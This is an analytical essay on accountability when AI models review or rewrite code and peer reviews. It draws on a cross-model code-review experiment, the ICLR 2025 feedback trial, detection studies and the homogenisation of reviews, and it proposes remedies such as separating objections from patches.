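Signatures would be more useful if they specified what the signer answers for. Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", decisions that a particular person must be able to explain, endorse, defend when challenged and correct if they prove wrong. In peer review, these might be the assessment of novelty, the main weaknesses and the final recommendation. The person doesn't have to keep a record of every prompt. Similarly, a maintainer could sign a statement that she has checked who can open an invoice, without claiming to have read the code that formats the page. Customers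 would then know which parts of the program a human had checked, and she would not take the blame for parts that nobody had asked her to read.

An organisation can also apply the counterfactual test to the human who approves changes, to check whether the approvals are real. It can plant a few faults among the changes and count how many the approver stops. It should remove any that get through before anyone uses the program, and repeat the test at different workloads. If the maintainer catches most of the planted faults when she has 20 changes a day and almost none when she has 200, the manager who set the pace should answer for the faults she misses.

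## When the reviewer becomes a co-author or replaces the author

A maintainer who signs for a change can usually question the programmer who wrote it. But if a reviewer has since rewritten the change, the programmer may not understand the new version, and the reviewer may be the only one who has read it. This becomes more likely as the reviewer supplies more of the content. The invoice function shows the range:

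| What the reviewer does | In the invoice function | What the reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a fault | "Line 12 lets in the wrong people" | Nothing |
| Explains it | "A missing account number passes the check" | A reason |
| Suggests a remedy | "Refuse any call without an account number" | An idea |
| Writes the patch | Sends two new lines for the programmer to insert | Some of the text |
| Rewrites the work | Replaces the whole function | All of the text |
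| Approves its own rewrite | Merges the new function | All of the text and the verdict on it |

These steps overlap. A good explanation of a problem often implies the fix, and a small patch can matter more than a large one, since deleting a single line can disable a security check. Approving a rewrite adds no content, but it comes last because it removes the last chance for anyone else to read the work.

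To decide where review ends, it helps to ask who can explain and defend a passage, and whether anyone else has examined it. If only the reviewer can explain and defend it, the reviewer is its author, and someone else still needs to review it.

Suppose the reviewer sends two new lines for the invoice function. If the programmer reads them and sees why they work before inserting them, she can defend them and has also checked the reviewer's idea. If she clicks "accept" without reading them, only the reviewer can defend them and nobody has reviewed them. The finished program looks the same either way, so a manager has to ask her to explain the lines to find out which happened.

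A model will explain any passage on request, but it can't be held accountable for the explanation, which is also why journals don't accept models as authors. At least one person should therefore be able to explain and defend the passage.

### What auditors call a self-review threat

Auditors have long had rules about this problem. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) describes a "self-review threat", the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate earlier work that they or a colleague at the same firm did, when a current task relies on it. For example, a firm that prepares a company's accounts and then audits them has to look for mistakes it may have made itself.

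Before an audit firm sells a client another service, the code requires it to consider whether the results could affect the client's accounting records, internal controls or financial statements, and whether the audit team would then evaluate or rely on the firm's own work. If both are true and the client is a listed company, the firm generally has to decline. For some smaller clients, it may be enough for a professional who took no part in the service to review the work.

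Proposing corrections to the accounts is still part of an audit, as long as the client's management decides whether to make them. An auditor who takes over those decisions is checking his own work. The code draws the line in roughly the same place as the two questions above.

The comparison with AI reviewers isn't perfect, because part of the worry about auditors is that they want to keep a paying client, and a model has no such motive. But an honest auditor who misunderstood a tax rule while preparing the accounts will probably misunderstand it again during the audit. Jin and colleagues found the same problem in small models, even in new sessions. A new session of the model that made an edit is therefore more like a colleague from the same firm than an outside auditor.

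### Referees who put their ideas into other people's papers

Human referees were shaping other people's papers long before language models. In *Publishing as Prostitution?*, the economist Bruno Frey (2003) argued that academics need publications to survive and that referees can in practice veto publication. An author who disagrees with a referee's demand must therefore comply or risk losing the publication. Frey compared this compliance to prostitution because authors sell views they do not hold. He wanted editors to decide whether a paper was worth publishing and referees to offer only suggestions, which the author could ignore.

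*The As-Is Journal Review Process* (Tsang and Frey, 2007) proposes that referees recommend accepting or rejecting a manuscript as it stands, without being able to require revisions as a condition of acceptance. If the editor accepts the paper, its authors choose which of the referees' suggestions to follow. The journal *Economic Inquiry* introduced a similar option in 2007, letting authors ask for a plain yes or no.

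There is some evidence that the problem is real. Bedeian (2003) surveyed authors from two leading management journals for *The Manuscript Review Process*, and about a quarter said they had made changes they thought were wrong. But authors are not neutral judges of their referees, and some of those changes may have been improvements.

The main reply to Frey is that referees' demands often make papers better. Laband (1990), in *Is There Value-Added from the Review Process in Economics?*, found that referees' comments were associated with more later citations, whereas editors' comments were not. This is weak evidence that the comments improved the papers, because referees may write more about papers that interest them. A better reason to allow revision is that many papers have a good idea and one serious but fixable mistake. Under as-is review, the journal must either reject such a paper or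 accept it and hope that the author fixes the mistake voluntarily.

Frey's argument does show that the amount of text a reviewer writes can be a misleading measure of their influence on a paper. If a referee who can block the paper suggests a remedy, the author may have to adopt it, even though she writes all the text herself. If the referee is a model and the author uses another model to make the required changes, perhaps nobody involved could defend the result.

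### A code experiment in which the reviewer returned a program

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether programmers who use two AI models should have one review the other's code, and which should be the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool) each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, and hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

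The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run anything. Its instructions were to look for bugs, missing cases and inefficiencies, and then return a complete program without any explanation. It could return the draft unchanged if it found the draft correct. These were the results, with Codex standing for GPT-5.5:

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed (of 116) | Failing drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
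|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | – | – |
| Codex | None | 83 (71.6%) | – | – |
| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |

Claude's review of Codex's drafts raised the pass rate by 18 percentage points (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons). Codex's review of Claude's drafts lowered it by almost 9 points (p = 0.046). Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review Codex's code, but not the reverse.

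However, the reviewers' real job was to submit a program, and they raised no objections that anyone could inspect. Whatever they returned went straight to the tests, so a reviewer that changed a draft was approving its own rewrite.

The 18-point gain from Claude's review of Codex's drafts could have occurred without any reviewing. If Claude had ignored every draft and solved the problems from scratch, the expected result would be about 106 passes, its score when working alone. The actual result was 104. If the two models' failures were unrelated, replacing every draft would have repaired about 30 of Codex's 33 failing drafts and broken about 7 of its 83 correct ones. Problems that are hard for both models would reduce both numbers, and the actual figures were 26 and 5. Claude may well still have read the drafts carefully and kept most of them.

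If Codex had replaced all of Claude's drafts with its own solutions, the pass rate would have fallen to about 72%, so it clearly did not. The actual rate was 83%, which is what we would expect if Codex had replaced a random 43% of the drafts. It could also have edited many more drafts in ways that left the answers correct. Xiang and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers rewrote a draft, so we can't tell from their results which of these happened.

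The best evidence of useful reviewing comes from Codex's work on its own drafts. Its pass rate rose to 84.5%, whereas starting from scratch should have left it at about 72% on average, so seeing the draft apparently helped. Some of the gain may have come from fixing a program's formatting rather than its logic, since one of Claude's repairs to a Codex draft only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program. Xiang and colleagues describe only a handful of examples, so it is unclear how common such repairs were.

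They suggest that Claude tends to fix one flaw and keep the writer's structure, whereas Codex tends to discard the draft and start over. In one problem, Codex did replace Claude's working program, which kept its numbers in a sorted list, with one that failed. But their own table lists their example of a careful repair by Claude as Codex repairing its own draft. In another of their examples of Codex discarding a structure, Codex only deleted a check that protected an unusual case. The suggestion may still be true, but these examples do little to support it.

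The experiment also doesn't establish that either mixed order is better overall, because the difference between 104 and 96 passes could be due to chance (p = 0.14 after correction). Someone free to choose would do better to use Claude alone, which solved 106 problems at about 23 cents each, while Codex with Claude as reviewer solved 104 at 44 cents. When the reviewer is that much stronger than the writer, the obvious improvement is to make the reviewer the writer and find a different reviewer.

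### When a model edits a human's review

The same shift can happen to the text of a review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a model commented on human-written reviews. Here the human is the author and the model is the reviewer.

The system checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of a model proposed comments, and further copies merged, criticised and formatted them. An hour after submitting a review, the reviewer received the comments privately and could ignore them. Of the 44,831 reviews, 22,467 were randomly selected for feedback, and 18,946 of these received it. Most of the other selected reviews were already good enough that the system made no comments.

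Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. A model that compared the versions estimated that reviewers had adopted 12,222 of 69,836 suggestions (17.5%). Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so this figure does not describe the average effect of receiving feedback.

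Thakkar and colleagues did not design the system to suggest new ideas. Three of the exchanges they print show how hard that limit is to keep:

- A reviewer complained that some theorems relied on a strong assumption. The model asked why this was a problem, and the reviewer returned with a detailed comparison to two earlier papers.
- A reviewer complained that a paper on image classification ignored other visual tasks. The model offered two questions that the reviewer might ask about those tasks, and the reviewer pasted in both word for word.
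- A reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. The model pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

In the first exchange, the model flagged a weakness and the human supplied the content. In the second, the model wrote part of the review. The reviewer may have agreed with both questions and been able to defend them, but the paper's authors could not tell that the questions came from a model. The third exchange is less clear. The feedback had answered the reviewer's question, but the authors then faced a more demanding one, which may have been what the reviewer meant all along.

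Any effect of such additions on decisions was too small to detect. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who had used this system and interviewed nine of them. Twenty-nine of the 51 had revised a review, more than twice the rate in the trial, so the sample probably overrepresents people who took the feedback seriously. Nineteen described their changes. The most common was added content, such as an explanation or example, followed by clearer wording. One interviewee guessed that adding two or three sentences based on the feedback had lengthened a comment from about 200 words to 250.

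Most of the revisions look like polish. One respondent reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Several found the comments too general to be useful, and one disliked having a critic tell him that his finished draft was inadequate. Experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the tool reduced people's sense of ownership or accountability. But when respondents rated the statement that using the AI made them feel less ownership, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average was 3.94, almost exactly neutral. If nobody had felt any loss, we would expect most people to disagree. The ratings varied widely, so some respondents probably did feel less ownership.

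### Who had the idea and who worded it

A reviewer who finds a flaw and has a model describe it can probably defend the criticism, even though the model wrote every sentence. A reviewer who puts a model's criticism into his own words may not be able to defend it, although a detector would class his text as human.

Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, in *PeerPrism*, built a collection of 20,690 reviews that separates these two kinds of origin. They started with 674 human reviews of 160 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Six models then transformed each review in four ways:

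- The model reworded the review without seeing the paper.
- The model extracted the reviewer's main points, and a new session wrote a review from those points alone.
- The model read the paper and expanded the review with further arguments.
- The model combined the review with four that models had written.

The reworded and extracted versions are meant to contain human ideas in a model's words, while the expanded and combined versions are meant to mix human and model ideas. The collection also includes 3,840 reviews that models wrote entirely by themselves.

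The best detectors were about 90% accurate at distinguishing original human reviews from fully model-written ones. But they often contradicted one another when a model had worded a human's ideas. Arabzadeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues explain in *From Doxa to Logos in Scientific Peer Review* that detectors based on word statistics responded to the source of the wording, while those that compared a review's meaning with model-written reviews of the same paper responded more to the source of the ideas.

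The labels in this collection depend on the models having followed their instructions. A model told only to reword a review may have added or dropped a point. The collection also has no reviews that express a model's ideas in a human's words. This is a serious gap, because a reviewer who submits such a review may be unable to defend its criticism, and a detector of AI wording would miss it. ICLR's newer policy partly addresses this by requiring reviewers who use a model to also submit their original assessment, although a reviewer could write that assessment after consulting a model.

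Arabzadeh and colleagues also argue that authorship doesn't determine whether a review is good, since humans write vague and unsupported reviews too. They work for or with Reviewerly, a company that sells tools for checking reviews, so they have a commercial reason to shift attention from detecting AI authorship to assessing quality. Their argument is still right about a single review, but it doesn't address what happens when many reviews get their ideas from the same few models.

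### Whether AI review makes work more alike

Reviews could start to cover the same problems, and papers could start to resemble each other because their authors follow similar advice. The evidence is much better for the effect on reviews.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measures how often reviews of the same paper raise the same problem. A model listed the separate problems in each review, then grouped those that were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number of problems in the shorter list. If one review names six problems and another names eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/6, or about 17%.

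Average overlap rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027. Each review listed slightly more problems on average in 2027 (7.3, up from 7.2), but three reviews together listed fewer distinct problems (19.0, down from 19.9). A third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12. About three-quarters of the problems in a third review were therefore still new, down from 85% the year before.

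Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited account for part of this. Across the 2026 and 2027 conferences, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Comparing reviews of the same paper matters because some papers have an obvious flaw that every reviewer will mention.

Gusev also tested whether the gap arose only because reviews in a model's style are easier to match. When a model polished human reviews from before ChatGPT, their overlap rose by only 0.5 points, and when it rewrote them from an outline, their overlap rose by 0.9. To check whether the detector flags people who would have raised common criticisms anyway, Gusev flagged the most AI-like reviews from 2020 to 2023, which people mostly wrote without AI tools. These reviews did not overlap clearly more than the rest.

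This is the strongest evidence that AI use is making reviews less distinct, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. Reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may differ in other ways, such as how much time they had. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, which could reflect AI use that the detector missed or something else. People did not check how the problems were grouped, although three other models gave similar results. Models also wrote all of the study's code and text under human supervision. This is disclosed, but it makes an independent replication more valuable. The randomised groups that Kim and colleagues created at ICML 2026 could provide a better test if someone counted the shared problems in each.

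The ICLR feedback trial could provide another test of whether comments from one model make reviewers think alike. It randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. If the comments have this effect, a paper's reviews should overlap more when all of them were selected.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a similar pattern with a cruder measure. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. Human reviews of the same ICLR paper scored 0.81 on average, and AI reviews scored 0.88. AI reviewers also repeated phrases across unrelated papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human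 reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The similarity score reflects both style and substance, so it can't show how many of the same faults two reviewers found.

The same work contains one of the few measurements of how AI review changes papers. A model received 60 ICLR submissions, each with an AI review, and rewrote them without human help. The average similarity of abstracts and introductions across papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or about 6.5%. Baumann and colleagues warn that science could drift towards an intellectual monoculture if many authors revised papers this way.

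That conclusion goes well beyond the measurement. A shared writing style could raise the similarity without changing a single research question. There was also no comparison with papers that the model rewrote on the basis of a human review, so the rewriting model may be responsible and not the AI review. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives some reason to think so. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which models revised essays using feedback from human experts, and reports that such feedback reduces the sameness that model revision introduces. (The count of 6,903 pairs in Baumann and colleagues' comparison is also puzzling, because 60 papers make only 1,770 pairs.)

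Other claims about papers becoming more alike are opinion. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) describes choosing two referees for their knowledge of theory when he was guest editor for a paper. Both wrote mainly about statistics and ended by asking for more discussion of ethics, which the paper already contained. He suspected that AI had written much of both reports and withdrew as editor. Nobody confirmed his suspicion, and the referees' statistical suggestions conflicted, which fits poorly with an argument about uniformity.

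Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, likewise argue that machine assessment may reward conventional research and penalise unusual ideas. Their experiments test a detector of AI-written reviews, so they provide no evidence for this claim. The claim is plausible, since a model trained on past reviews might well give higher scores to papers that resemble earlier successes. But human referees have long had a reputation for conservatism, and nobody has yet shown that models are more conservative.

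Some uniformity would be welcome. If every reviewer checked the sample size, reviews would overlap more and fewer papers would have inadequate samples. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) acknowledges that standardised reviews could be useful but warns that authors lose the chance to hear from several independent experts. The loss matters most when a paper's main fault is one the models all tend to miss.

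### If the result is better, does authorship matter?

Someone could object that this concern about authorship is misplaced. A customer wants her invoices to stay private and doesn't care who wrote the function. If Claude's rewrites raise the number of working programs from 83 to 104, it seems perverse to complain that Claude did more than review.

The objection is right about the finished program. If reliable tests cover everything that matters, every program that passes them is equally good, whoever wrote it. But such tests are often missing when people most need a reviewer. Xiang and colleagues had hidden tests, so they could count the 13 correct programs that Codex broke. A company without such tests would have received 13 faulty programs in place of correct ones and been told that a second model had reviewed everything.

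Another AI reviewer's judgment that the result is better is not enough either, because models tend to prefer model-written papers. Li and colleagues therefore tracked individual criticisms as authors in their simulated conference revised their papers. They set aside 56 issues that rewording could not fix, such as a missing experiment. Of the remaining 174, 81 (about 47%) improved. The revisions made some papers better, but more than half of the issues that editing could have fixed did not improve.

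Rewriting can also add faults that readers cannot notice. Baumann and colleagues found that most of the model's changes to the 60 papers were stylistic, but many of the more substantial ones were interpretations that the experiments did not support. A scientific paper reports what its authors did and found, so an author who cannot say where a sentence came from can no longer vouch for it. With code, the problem may appear later, when somebody has to change a function and finds that nobody understands why it works.

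Finally, every paper could improve slightly while the field as a whole became worse off. If a model's reviews lead 100 research groups to add the same standard experiment, each paper may improve, but the groups may give up 100 different experiments to make room for it. Comparing the old and new versions of any single paper wouldn't reveal this loss. This harm is possible, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it has happened.

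Authorship affects how people can check a result and who can repair it later, but not whether the result is correct. It matters less when the independent tests are better.

### Keeping edits under review

One remedy is to separate objections from patches. The reviewer first states what is wrong, and somebody decides whether the objection is sound before anyone considers a new version. For Claude's sorted list, Codex would have had to identify a fault in a program that worked. It might have invented one, but the author could then have refuted it, which isn't possible when the reviewer silently rewrites the program. Xiang and colleagues similarly suggest that the reviewer first decide whether to intervene. The extra step takes time, and some objections are easier to understand with a patch beside them, so the reviewer might prepare both and release the patch only after someone accepts the objection.

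A right to decline changes protects an author who knows better than the reviewer. At ICLR, nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received feedback didn't change their reviews. One respondent in Chen and colleagues' survey said that the model had misunderstood what he was asking for and told him to add other requests that didn't help. He could ignore it, but as Frey pointed out, an author facing a referee with a veto cannot. To protect that author, the reviewer should refuse the work only if the fault is still present, and the author should be free to reject the reviewer's patch and fix the fault differently. The right doesn't protect authors who accept every change without reading it.

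The easiest remedy is to keep a record of who changed what. Most software projects already have one, because version control stores every change with the name of whoever submitted it. GitHub also lists a reviewer as a co-author when a programmer applies the reviewer's suggested edit. Documents need a similar record, ideally one that shows where an idea came from as well as who typed it. A record doesn't prevent faults, but it shows the next reader which passages are new and keeps the old version available.

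Keeping the original draft when a reviewer rewrites it can help a lot. In the code experiment, Codex's rewrites of Claude's drafts reduced the number of correct programs from 106 to 96. But for 109 of the 116 problems, at least one of the two versions was correct, so someone who could always tell which version worked would have ended up with 109 correct programs. No real reader is that good, but using tests that the reviewer did not write to choose between versions could achieve part of that improvement.

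Only a fresh review of the rewrite looks directly for faults that the rewrite introduced, but it has to be quite good to be worthwhile. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 correct ones and repaired 3 faulty ones. A fresh reviewer who could send rewrites back would have had to catch 10 of the 13 broken programs, without rejecting any of the 3 repairs, just to match Claude's result with no review. Leaving the drafts alone would have been simpler. When Claude reviewed Codex, there were only 5 broken programs to catch and 26 repairs to preserve, so the fresh reviewer's main task would have been to avoid rejecting good repairs.

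If the fresh reviewer also edits, those edits need review too, and the process may never end. The simplest way to stop it is to let the last reviewer accept or return the new version, but not change it. The last reviewer should also see the old and new versions side by side without knowing which is which, and should preferably be a different model from the one that made the changes.

Nobody will want a fresh review of every small edit, but exempting short edits is risky, as the deleted check in Codex's own program shows. It would be safer to exempt changes that cannot affect meaning, such as changes to the layout of code. Software can often verify automatically that the meaning is unchanged. For other edits, the programmer can begin by explaining each changed line to a colleague. If he follows her explanation of a line, two people have examined that part of the reviewer's work, and the fresh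 review can concentrate on the lines she couldn't explain.
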